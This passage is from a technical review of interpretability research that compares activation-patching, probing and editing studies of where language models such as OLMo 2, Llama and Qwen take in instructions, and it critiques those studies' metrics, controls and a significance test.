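The choice of target run and metric can also change which parts a study identifies. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of disrupting the repeated name in the Mary and John task, replacing it with the other name and adding random noise to its vector. They patched each attention head in turn and counted it as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They could check the results against earlier, more detailed work that had identified the heads involved.

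With probability as the metric, replacing the name detected three of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name and one of the three that copy the correct name to the output. Adding noise detected two of the first group and none of the second. With the logit difference, the two methods detected equal numbers from each group, though noise detected one head that replacement missed. Neither method detected more than one of the three copying heads. By some metrics, noise also made a head that normally helps appear to hurt, probably because it disrupted the head's attention to the earlier name.

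These results are from one small model and one task, but they matter for comparing the instruction studies. Pola and Balasubramanian use a different metric and type of target run than Bigoulaeva and colleagues, so if the two studies report different layers, the cause could be the method rather than the models.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer for ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer where patching locates a fact is the best place to change it, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact and layer, they measured the tracing effect and how much an edit at that layer raised the probability of a new, false answer.

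Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

Part of the explanation may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the choice of layer alone explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

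An edit can succeed through a dormant pathway, by creating a new route to the answer in a layer that never held the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is often close to an intervention along a single direction in an MLP's hidden state. When they removed the null-space part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect, with every score below 0.001. So a successful edit to a layer's weights would not confirm that the layer had held the instruction.

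### What a probe can read and what the model uses

The copying network also shows that a probe can read information from a value the model does not use. The network's first hidden value always equals the input, so a probe could read the input from it perfectly, yet changing that value never changes the output. A probe learns its own weights, so it can use any pattern in a state, including patterns that the model's later layers do not read.

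*Encoded but Not Decoded* examines this gap with 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John does, even though Mary is the nearer name. On sentences like the second, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B answered a direct question correctly only 25.0% of the time, while a probe recovered the right person with 90.3% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the model's states corrected none of the 18 wrong answers at any strength tested.

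Patching whole states did repair some answers, but in the instruction-tuned models it worked best about ten layers after the probe's best layer. The last column subtracts the repair rate for incorrect source states, as before, and covers questions about "promised" sentences.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for patching | Difference in repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
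| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

Instruction tuning may delay the point at which the model can use the information. The ten-layer gap is rather uncertain, however. Patching began at the probe's best layer, so it could not have found an earlier peak. Only the 0.6B models allow a direct comparison of the same network before and after instruction tuning. For "promised" sentences alone, the probe on the tuned 0.6B model did best at layer 19, which would make the gap seven layers.

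The smaller models' probes may also have learned something simpler than who is leaving. When the probes were tested on verbs absent from their training data, only the 14B model's probe stayed accurate on these sentences. The 14B model is therefore better evidence of a gap between where a probe can read the information and where the model uses it. However, its patching effect was similar from layer 22 to layer 27, so the gap could be five to ten layers.

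## At which layer does the model stop reading the instruction and start acting on it?

Pola and Balasubramanian looked for an "onset", their term for a layer at which a model has finished reading an instruction and begins to carry it out. They tested instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks that need no outside knowledge.

In the key-value task, the prompt lists two fields with their values and asks for one of the values. In quote attribution, two people each propose a place to go, and the model must name the person who wanted to go to a particular one. Letter selection asks for the first or last letter of a word. The two prompts in each pair differ only in a keyword, as in this key-value pair from Pola and Balasubramanian:

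| Part of the prompt | Target prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Content | glyph: sigma, fruit: orange | same |
| Rule | return exactly the value for the requested field | same |
| Keyword | glyph | fruit |
| Format | one word | same |
| Correct answer | sigma | orange |

A patch at layer 5, for example, replaces the target run's state at "glyph" with the source run's state at "fruit". The model produces its answer at the last token, and attention has to carry information about the requested field there from the keyword's position. If that transfer happens after layer 5, the last token receives "fruit" and the model answers "orange". If it happens in the first five layers, the patch comes too late and the model answers "sigma".

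The flip rate at layer ℓ, over N pairs of prompts, is

F(ℓ) = (1/N) Σₙ 1[patched answer to pair n = source answer to pair n]

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. To find the onset, Pola and Balasubramanian fit a single step to the curve. For each possible break k, let a be the mean flip rate up to layer k and b the mean after it. The squared error is

S(k) = Σ_(ℓ≤k) (F(ℓ) − a)² + Σ_(ℓ>k) (F(ℓ) − b)²

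The onset is the k with the smallest error, with at least two layers on each side.

In every model and task, keyword patches usually changed the answer up to the onset and rarely did after it. The onset varied somewhat between tasks and models. Pola and Balasubramanian mark it on their plots but don't list the layer numbers. The onset stayed at about the same depth when they chained two tasks, such as asking for the first letter of the value in a chosen field. In the 8B model, patches at the last token had no effect before the onset and began to work shortly after it, but they never changed as many answers as the keyword patches did. Control patches in the content changed no answers, but those patches copied identical states, as explained earlier.

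### What the drop in flip rate means

The design fixes the flip rate at both ends of the keyword curve. Copying the keyword's state before the first layer is the same as replacing the word, so the answer flips whenever the model gets the source prompt right. Copying it after the last layer has no effect, because the model computes its answer from the last token. The flip rate therefore has to fall between these two points, and the experiment can only show where and how steeply.

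The step fit also gives an onset even when there is no step. If the flip rate in a 16-layer model fell by the same amount at each layer, from 100% at the first to 0% at the last, the fit would put the onset at layer 8, although nothing special happens there. Pola and Balasubramanian describe a sharp drop for single tasks but curves that taper off for two-step tasks, so the onset is probably less meaningful for two-step tasks.

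The weaker effect at the last token is puzzling. After the last layer, the state at the last token completely determines the answer, so copying it must reproduce the source run's answer. At late enough layers, last-token patches should therefore flip as many answers as the earliest keyword patches. A detail of the set-up seems a likelier explanation than Pola and Balasubramanian's suggestion that the last token holds a weaker, compressed form of the instruction. For example, formatting tokens may have followed the token they patched.

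*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) did find a complete handover to the last token when the base version of Llama-3-8B added two numbers of up to three digits. Copying the last token's state from one run into another never transferred the first run's sum up to layer 16, and always did from layer 17. Copying the states at all the other positions instead transferred the sum about 99% of the time up to layer 16 and about 0% afterwards. Switching off attention from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of answers correct, but switching it off from layer 17 onwards left almost none correct, so the attention in layer 17 seems to complete the transfer.

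The handover from the instruction tokens to later positions can be more gradual. Laubrock swapped states between the base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo 2 and measured how much of the difference in their answers each swap transferred. Putting the SFT model's states at the instruction tokens into the base model transferred 34–48% of the difference at layers 6 to 10. States at the positions after the text transferred about as much at these layers, so both sets of positions mattered at the same depth.

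### Is the keyword an instruction?

The keyword in the key-value task is arguably just an argument to a fixed lookup instruction. The same applies to the place name in quote attribution, so only letter selection changes the operation.

The same kind of curve appears when the patched word is not an instruction. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) took three 32-layer models and replaced the state at "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with the state at "France" from another prompt. Patching before roughly the last third of the layers changed the answer to "Paris", while patching later left it as "Rome". Since the request for a capital never changed, a sharp drop is not specific to instructions.

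Another experiment replaced the states of all earlier tokens with random vectors. The models still named capitals as accurately as usual if the replacement came in about the last 30% of layers, but a maths model doing simple sums stayed as accurate only if it came in the last 10%. The depth at which earlier positions stop mattering therefore depends on the task and the model, even without any change of instruction.

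The two-step result is also weaker evidence than it may seem. One prompt lists a colour (indigo) and an animal (camel) and asks for the first letter of the selected value. Changing the keyword from "color" to "animal" changes the answer from "i" to "c", but only the lookup depends on the keyword. Once that information has left the keyword's position, the model can extract the first letter without returning to it. The onset should therefore stay at the same layer, however late the second step happens. Changing "first letter" to "last letter" in these prompts would better test when the model takes in the second step.

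### Has the model started acting by the onset?

The onset is the layer at which patching the keyword stops working, but the model could have begun the task earlier. Because the content comes before the keyword, the state at "fruit" may already contain "orange", and later layers would then only move the finished answer to the last token. Both prompts contain the same record, so the patched model should answer "orange" whether the patch moved the request or the answer.

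Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, separated the two by using a different text in each prompt. Suppose the source prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while the target prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. They copied the whole residual stream at the last token from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time. For Pythia-2.8b, a base model with 32 layers, the results correspond to these answers:

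| Layer of the patch | Answer | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | Neither the request nor the answer |
| 15–16 | Paris | The request |
| After 27 | Valencia | The answer |

"Paris" matters because neither run would give that answer without a patch. At layers 15 and 16, the patched model was as accurate on these combined questions as it normally is on ordinary ones. Variengien and Winsor call this method request patching. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies a model that processes both images and text, also uses prompt pairs that lead to a different answer for each kind of information a patch could move.

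Variengien and Winsor tested request patching on 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and 15 retrieval tasks, including translation and code. In 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task they studied, the patched model kept at least 70% of the probability it normally gives to a correct answer. For question answering, the effect of patching appeared between about 40% and 80% of the way through the layers. This range seemed the same in the Falcon models with and without instruction tuning, so tuning may not change when the request reaches the last token. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the effect peaked at layers 39 to 43 for every task.

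A patch like this could work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. To check, Variengien and Winsor ran Pythia-2.8b on an ordinary prompt with the same story and question as the patched run. The later components' attention patterns and direct effects on the answer differed by less than 12% between the two runs, which suggests that the patch triggered the model's normal retrieval process.

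Request patching also countered misleading text in a prompt. With text inserted to make the model name the wrong city, Pythia-12b answered only 15.5% of questions correctly. Copying in the last token's state from a single clean prompt raised this to 97.5%. The clean prompt had a different story and a different answer, so the copied state must have supplied the request.

However, request patching does not separate a task from its argument. Both prompts ask the model to retrieve something. "City" and "main character" select different items from a story, just as "glyph" and "fruit" select different fields from a record. The sudden change at layer 15 also does not mean that the model only starts processing the question there. Variengien and Winsor think much of that processing happens earlier, at the question's own tokens, and that attention then carries the result to the last token.

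The order of the prompt affects where the model carries out the instruction. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that ask Llama-70B to find, for example, the fruit in a list. At the end of the prompt, the query states of a small set of attention heads in the middle layers encode what to look for. Query states are the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to. Copying them into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in another list made the model favour the fruit in that list in 86% of cases.

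The transfer worked poorly when the question came before the list. With that order, the model relies more on marking each item as a match or not while it processes the list, so it begins the task well before the last token. Pola and Balasubramanian put the content first in all their prompts, so they couldn't have observed this pattern.

### Delays between reading and answering

A model can also finish reading the question long before it retrieves the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of the characters believes a container holds. They patched the last token in a pair of prompts where the source answer was "tea" and the target answer was "coffee".

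Patches between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", the other drink in the target story. The state there evidently encoded whether the correct drink came first or second in the story, but not yet the drink itself. Patches produced "tea" only after layer 56. The question's information had reached the last token by layer 34, and the model fetched the answer about 20 layers later. In between, it had already done part of the task by working out which drink was correct, so a single onset cannot describe both steps.

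Arithmetic fits Pola and Balasubramanian's account better. *All for One* (2025) found that models can do mental arithmetic accurately when only a few middle layers pass information to the last token and all later calculation happens at that token. Here the model reads first and then calculates, perhaps because it can't compute a sum until it has brought the numbers together.

An instruction that forbids something can take effect in even later layers. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions such as what the capital of France is, and told it not to use the obvious word. Rana replaced states in this run with states from a run without the ban. Replacing them in early layers had no effect. Replacing them in layers 20 to 27, the last eight of 28, raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 38 percentage points in cases where the model had obeyed.

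Rana also applied the model's output step to intermediate states to get word probabilities. When the model obeyed despite a strong tendency to use the forbidden word, that word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell. The ban therefore changed the preferred answer in the last few layers, after the forbidden word had become a strong candidate.

The depth may also vary more between model families than the Llama results suggest. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared each layer's states with and without a system prompt in 17 instruction-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters. The similarity between the two conditions fell most steeply in the first 6% of the network in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, but in the last 6% in OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and most of the Qwen models.

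These depths are not directly comparable with the onset, because a model's states can change greatly at a different layer from the one where a patch stops changing the answer. In the 14 smaller models, a probe could identify the type of system prompt with over 85% accuracy at every layer. So in the models where the steepest fall came late, information about the instruction was present well before it.

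## Does the model summarise the instruction before it reads the query?

In the Egypt prompt, the instruction comes first, so the model must at least partly process it before reaching the query. How far that processing gets is less clear. Bigoulaeva and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. In eager processing, the model condenses the instruction into a summary by the time the instruction ends, then uses that summary to identify the task when processing later tokens. In just-in-time processing, the model identifies the task during or after processing the query, using individual words of the instruction as needed.

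They expect eager processing to produce a localized representation and just-in-time processing to produce a distributed one. But a model could finish interpreting the instruction before the query and still store the result across several tokens, with part of it at "country" and part at "capital". A usable summary at a single token would therefore support the eager hypothesis, but the absence of one wouldn't refute it.

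### Copying the end of the instruction

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2, each at its base, SFT and DPO checkpoints, on eight tasks. Four of the tasks form two pairs, and both tasks in a pair use the same queries. Given an adjective, the model must state either its comparative or its antonym. Given an animal, it must state either its typical colour or whether it can fly. The other four tasks come from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. In these, the model must judge whether an interpretation of a metaphor is correct, decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no, count the objects listed in a sentence, or identify which of two statements is sarcastic.

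Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied the state at the last instruction token into a filler token before a bare query. They tried each layer alone and every pair of layers, for a total of 136 combinations in the 16-layer 1B model and 528 in the 32-layer 7B model. If the copied state contains a summary that the model can use at later tokens, the correct answer should rank higher even though the prompt doesn't contain the instruction.

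The table gives the largest gain in the answer's reciprocal rank for each task and checkpoint, averaged over queries.

| Task | 1B base | 1B SFT | 1B DPO | 7B base | 7B SFT | 7B DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Animal's colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Can it fly? | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
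| Metaphor | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Indirect reply | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Counting objects | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | missing | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Sarcasm | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

On the paired tasks, the best patches add 0.04 to 0.17 in the 1B models and 0.01 to 0.13 in the 7B models. A patch that moved every answer from far down the ranking to first place would add nearly 1. A gain of 0.17 could mean that every answer moved from far down to sixth place, or that 17% of the answers moved from far down to first place and the rest did not move. In the 1B SFT model, no patch measurably improved the answer's rank on any of the BigBench tasks, and some patches lowered it slightly on the sarcasm task.

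These numbers are also the highest scores among 136 or 528 combinations, selected and measured on the same queries. They would probably be slightly lower on new queries.

### Is one token sufficient?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the last instruction token "stores sufficient instruction information" across models and tasks. If so, restoring the token's state should restore the behaviour. The gains in the table support the weaker claim that the token often holds some information that helps the model answer.

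How much weaker depends on how well the models do with the full instruction, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues don't report a reciprocal rank for that condition. Suppose a model ranks the right answer first for half of the queries when it has the instruction, and far down for all of them when it doesn't. The instruction then raises the mean reciprocal rank by at least 0.5, so a gain of 0.17 recovers at most about a third of that, and a gain of 0.04 at most 8%. Where the model does badly even with the instruction, there may be little to recover, which could explain some of the zeros on BigBench. But it doesn't obviously explain the metaphor task, where the 1B base model gained 0.13 and the SFT model made from it gained nothing.

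In the abstract of their ACL 2026 paper, Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the instruction representation "fairly localized". Their patching can't show that it is localized to particular token positions, because they patched only one position.

Part of the gain may not reflect the specific task. Comparing against a target run without any instruction can't separate the effect of the task from that of a general readiness to answer or the expected form of the answer. Some of the best scores also came from surprisingly early layers. In the 1B SFT model, copying only the state after the first layer gave the full 0.08 on comparatives and 0.13 on antonyms. Information from earlier words has had only one chance to reach the last token by then, so some of the improvement could come from replacing an odd filler token with ordinary punctuation.

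The paired tasks would allow a good control. For the query "happy", the state from the comparative instruction should raise "happier" relative to "sad", and the state from the antonym instruction should do the reverse. Anything the two states share, including readiness and punctuation, would cancel out. Bigoulaeva and colleagues don't report this comparison, although they already had the prompts for it.

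### Ranks and logits disagree

The changes in raw logits differed from the changes in rank. In the 1B base model, every patch of one or two layers lowered the correct answer's logit on both adjective tasks, by at least 5.42 for antonyms and 5.94 for comparatives. Every patch also lowered it on the flying task, where this model had the largest rank gain in the table. In the 7B SFT model, every patch lowered it on the adjective tasks too, but the minimum drops were smaller, at 0.84 and 1.75.

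A patch can lower an answer's logit and still raise its rank. If it lowers the answer's logit by 5 and its competitors' logits by 6, the answer becomes more likely. Conversely, when the 1B base model counted objects, the best patch raised the answer's logit by 8.72, but no patch improved the answer's reciprocal rank. Raw logits are therefore weak evidence either for or against a summary.

Drops of more than 5 suggest that the patch disturbs the model considerably, possibly because the filler is the first token of the target prompt. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that models attend disproportionately to the first token, and that this may help keep their computations stable. Overwriting that token's state could therefore have effects unrelated to instructions.

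Patching the last layer also seems to change the logit for one of the paired tasks, which is odd. A patch to that layer's output at the filler token can't affect the answer, because no attention follows it. In the 1B models the last layer is layer 15, and adding it to a patch doesn't change the best BigBench logits. But on the colour task in the base model, patching layer 6 alone raised the logit by 0.55, while patching layers 6 and 15 raised it by 1.08. The BigBench and paired-task logits may come from slightly different procedures.

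### Summaries at punctuation marks

The last instruction token is a full stop or a colon in all eight tasks. Some independent evidence suggests that models collect information at such tokens. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) used short stories containing statements such as "John loves parties." When no padding followed these statements, intervening on their full stops had 0.29 times the effect of intervening on the statements themselves. When 22 irrelevant tokens followed, the ratio was 1.15. The model evidently relied more on the full stops as the original words became more distant. In Bigoulaeva and colleagues' prompts, the query follows the instruction directly, so a summary may matter less there than in a long prompt.

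Other results suggest that this behaviour varies between models. Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on small logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set states in a layer to zero, either all except those at full stops and question marks, or only those. Punctuation was both sufficient and necessary in five of 12 layers in GPT-2 Small, one of 24 in a DeepSeek model, and none in a Gemma model.

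In GPT-2, keeping only the question mark was enough in the last five layers, but the question mark comes at the end of these puzzles, so this may just be the usual transfer of information to the final position. A more direct test copied the state at the first full stop from one puzzle into another. In the DeepSeek model, this produced the source puzzle's answer about 60% of the time at layer 4, compared with about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but Gemma showed almost no effect at any layer. A summary found at the end of an instruction in OLMo 2 may therefore be absent in other model families.

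### What instruction tuning changes

If instruction tuning taught models to summarise instructions, the copied state should have little effect in a base model and a larger one after SFT and DPO. Bigoulaeva and colleagues say that the tuned 7B models improve more than the base model in both logits and ranks. Their logits fit this description. On the flying task, the best patch raised the answer's logit by 0.66 in the base model, 4.11 after SFT and 5.36 after DPO, and the order is the same for all seven tasks with complete data.

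As they stand, the rank results give no sign that post-training creates the summary or makes it more useful to later tokens. Averaged over the four paired tasks, the best gain in answer rank from patching is 0.07 at every 7B checkpoint. In the 1B models, it is 0.14 for the base model, just under 0.10 after SFT and 0.09 after DPO. The 1B logits on the BigBench tasks also favour the base model. It would help to know where the answers ranked before the patch, since a checkpoint that already ranks them fairly high has less to gain.

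The best layers do shift somewhat. For the flying task in the 1B models, the best pair was layers 4 and 8 in the base model and layers 3 and 7 in both tuned versions. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that post-training refines existing representations, and they observe that the useful combinations are more spread out in the tuned models. (Whether the layers within a combination work jointly is a separate issue from whether a summary exists.)

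The probe mentioned in the introduction supports the same conclusion, since it was over 98% accurate in base models too. Bigoulaeva and colleagues used a language model to write 200 paraphrases of each instruction and checked them by hand. They then trained the linear probe to identify the task from the state at the last instruction token. With eight tasks, guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Separating the tasks takes more than two dimensions, since the comparative and antonym instructions overlapped in a two-dimensional plot.

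High probe accuracy on paraphrases is weak evidence that the last token represents what the model should do. Most rewordings of "state its antonym" probably keep the word "antonym" or use a close synonym, and such words would rarely appear in instructions for the other tasks. The probe could therefore succeed even if the last token had only collected some of the instruction's vocabulary. In the 1B SFT model, the probe identified all four BigBench tasks almost perfectly, yet copying the same token's states did not measurably improve the rank of the answers.

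### Task representations that appear just before the answer

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. Their prompts give up to 32 worked examples, such as "Q: Germany A: Berlin", followed by a new question. There is no written instruction, so the model has to infer the task. They ran their experiments on base versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main ones on Qwen3 models.

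They copied the state at the final colon, just before the answer, into the same position in a prompt that contained only a question. The two prompts asked about different items, so copying a finished answer would not have helped. For each task, they chose a single layer using 50 queries, then measured accuracy on the remaining queries. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, states from prompts with more examples restored higher accuracy. On the other two, which required counting colours or fruits in a list, even states from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples themselves gave.

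Li and colleagues then tried the other tokens that every example shares ("Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A"), copying each one's state into the matching token of the prompt without examples. Accuracy stayed near zero for most tasks, but a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens. The probe still did well on nine list tasks with the same vocabulary, such as choosing the first word or reversing the order, so word differences can't fully explain its success.

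The model also seems to prepare tasks one at a time. Some prompts combined several tasks. For example, "opponent, iDisk" required "ally, Apple", an antonym followed by a manufacturer. Copying the state at the final colon restored only the first task. To restore a later task, Li and colleagues had to copy the state at the comma just before it, which worked in 20% to 46% of cases depending on the model. Copying the colon's state into the comma worked in at most 0.4% of cases. They think the full representation of a later task may be spread over the colon and the comma, because the success rates for later tasks were lower than for single tasks.

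### Do the two studies conflict?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues use "just-in-time" to mean that the model interprets the instruction only once it has the query. Li and colleagues use it to mean that a state that can transfer the task to another prompt appears only where the model needs it, even though the task is identifiable well before that. Their experiments also differ in several other ways.

| | Bigoulaeva and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
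|---|---|---|
| Source of the task | Written instruction | Worked examples |
| Main position tested | End of the instruction, before the query | Final colon, after the query |
| Layers patched together | One or two, with some tests of three | One |
| Score | Gain in reciprocal rank | Share of exact answers |

The difference in scoring could explain much of the apparent disagreement. A patch that moved an answer from 1,000th place to sixth would add about 0.17 to its reciprocal rank, as much as the largest gain in Bigoulaeva and colleagues' results, but would not improve accuracy. So Li and colleagues could have found no transfer at a token that Bigoulaeva and colleagues would count as holding a summary.

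Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that connects the two designs. In their prompts, the colon after the last "Q" is closest to the end of an instruction, because it follows all the examples and precedes the query. Copying its state into the same position had almost no effect, but copying it into the final colon partly restored the task in some cases. So usable information about the task was present before the query.

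In the 27B Gemma model, probes trained on the other tokens and tested on the final colon identified the task with 100% accuracy for most tasks and about 75% to 81% for list operations, where chance was about 3%. This suggests that the signal identifying the task takes a similar form in the early and late representations. The state at the final colon also contains something that lets the model act on that signal.

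The results are consistent with each other if models encode the task early and later build the version that drives the answer, at the position where the answer begins. That would also agree with Variengien and Winsor's finding that a request reaches the last token in the middle layers. The end of the instruction carries some information about the task, which supports eager processing in a limited sense, but the results don't support the stronger idea that the rest of the model reads a finished summary from that position alone.

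This reconciliation is tentative because models may handle written instructions and worked examples with partly different attention heads. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that patching several layers at once might reveal usable representations they missed. Running both kinds of prompt through the same model, at the same positions and with the same score, would remove most of the uncertainty.

Both studies also test only whether a copied state can restore the task, not what the model relies on when it has the whole prompt. *Where Does In-Context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* comes closer to testing this by preventing five models from attending to the instructions and examples from a chosen layer onwards. In translation and code generation, the models no longer needed that attention after a certain layer. The task must have reached the later tokens by then, but it could have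 come from a summary or directly from the instruction's separate words. One could test this by blocking the later tokens' attention to the last instruction token alone, and then to all the other instruction tokens instead. If the model relies on a summary at the last token, the first block should reduce performance much more than the second.

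## Do the layers carry the instruction jointly or separately?

The best patches in Bigoulaeva and colleagues' experiment often combined states from two layers. They argue that these states work jointly, because copying two of them at once improves the answer by more than the sum of their separate improvements. They call this superadditivity and write it as

f(xᵢ ∪ xⱼ) ≥ f(xᵢ) + f(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the states at the last instruction token after layers i and j, and f is the gain in the answer's reciprocal rank or logit from copying them into the filler token. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the inequality holds to a significant degree for every model and task. Their scores show a joint effect for some pairs of layers but not others, most clearly when the question is whether an animal can fly. However, the significance test appears to contain an error that makes its p-values uninformative.

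### Why a joint effect would matter

Most searches for important parts of a model patch one part at a time and keep those with large effects. Bigoulaeva and colleagues warn that this method can underestimate the importance of a part whose influence depends on another part.

This problem doesn't go away with more single patches, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show with a simple case. Suppose part A feeds part B, and a single number describes the output of each. Let a₀ be A's output in the unpatched run, and let B compute b = ma + c unless a researcher overwrites it. Now suppose the model's score includes the term

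λ(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

If the researcher patches only A, then B recomputes its output and the second bracket is zero. If the researcher patches only B, then A keeps its original output and the first bracket is zero. Single patches therefore give the same results whether λ is 0 or 1,000, so distinguishing these values requires a joint patch. The contrast between single and joint patching is less extreme in real models. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the interaction that Kadu and colleagues predicted was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) under joint patching as under single patching.

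However, an interaction that single patches might miss can be small. Kadu and colleagues also tested two connected attention heads from the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete the Mary and John sentences. In the median run, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, although they treat this result as exploratory.

Interactions can also make a joint effect smaller. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of a joint patch equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term, positive or negative, for every subset of two or more patched parts. On the same task, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the drop of about 4.7 from replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit.

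Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that superadditivity rules out describing the model as a directed acyclic graph, the usual format for circuits, because each edge connects only two nodes. This seems too strong, because a node in a causal graph can depend on its parents in any way, including on their product. Superadditivity would be a problem for methods that score each edge separately, but it doesn't rule out the graph itself.

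### Which layers work better together?

For each task and checkpoint, Bigoulaeva and colleagues list the ten highest-scoring patches, ranking single layers and pairs together. A single layer missing from the list can't have scored higher than the tenth entry, so the table gives the tenth entry's score as an upper limit where the exact score is missing. All scores are gains in reciprocal rank, and layer 0 is the first layer.

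| Task and model | Layers | First layer alone | Second layer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it fly? 1B base | 4 and 8 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Can it fly? 7B base | 0 and 11 | 0.01 | at most 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Can it fly? 7B SFT | 0 and 13 | 0.02 | at most 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Can it fly? 1B SFT | 3 and 7 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Animal's colour, 1B SFT | 3 and 13 | at most 0.08 | at most 0.08 | 0.11 |
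| Animal's colour, 1B base | 6 and 7 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Antonym, 1B SFT | 3 and 14 | 0.14 | at most 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Antonym, 1B DPO | 0 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

In the first three rows, the joint gain is larger than the sum of the two single gains, even allowing for rounding, so these pairs are superadditive on average for the queries tested. Adding a third layer helped further in the 1B base model, where layers 5, 8 and 10 together gave 0.22. However, the interaction between these layers may involve the yes-or-no form of the answer rather than the question of flight.

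The colour task in the 1B SFT model also supports the claim, though less directly. The single-layer gains are unknown and could account for the best pair's 0.11, but the best triple, layers 3, 5 and 13, gave 0.18. If effects simply added, the triple's effect would be half the sum of its three pairs' effects, because each layer belongs to two of the pairs. Two of those pairs gave 0.11 and the third gave at most 0.08, so the triple would have reached at most about 0.15. The interactions among these three layers must therefore be positive overall.

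On the adjective tasks, by contrast, copying a second layer often added little or nothing. In the 1B SFT model, copying layer 3 alone worked as well on antonyms as copying the best pair. On comparatives, a single layer matched the best pair at all three 1B checkpoints. In the 1B base model, layers 6 and 7 together gave 0.14 on the colour task, well below 0.21, the sum of their separate gains. In the 1B DPO model, copying layers 0 and 3 together worked less well on antonyms than copying either one alone.

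### What the significance test compared

Bigoulaeva and colleagues support the general claim with a t-test for each of the ten best patches. A one-sample t-test divides the difference between an observed mean and a reference value by the standard error of the mean. Their printed values fit a test on 100 queries, each scored 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. If s is the share of queries for which it holds, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/99). The natural reference value is 0.5, meaning that the inequality holds for half of the queries. But the printed values match this formula instead:

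t = (s − 50) / √(s(1 − s)/99)

The reference value was apparently 50, perhaps because someone meant 50%. A share can't be larger than 1, so the test gives an enormous negative t-value whatever the data.

| Share of queries | t against 0.5 | t against 50 | A patch with this printed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −49.0 | −4,999 | Counting objects, 1B base, layers 3 and 4 |
| 0.39 | −2.2 | −1,012 | Can it fly? 1B SFT, layers 3 and 7 |
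| 0.50 | 0.0 | −985 | Can it fly? 1B DPO, layers 3 and 7 |
| 0.88 | 11.6 | −1,504 | Antonym, 1B SFT, layers 3 and 14 |
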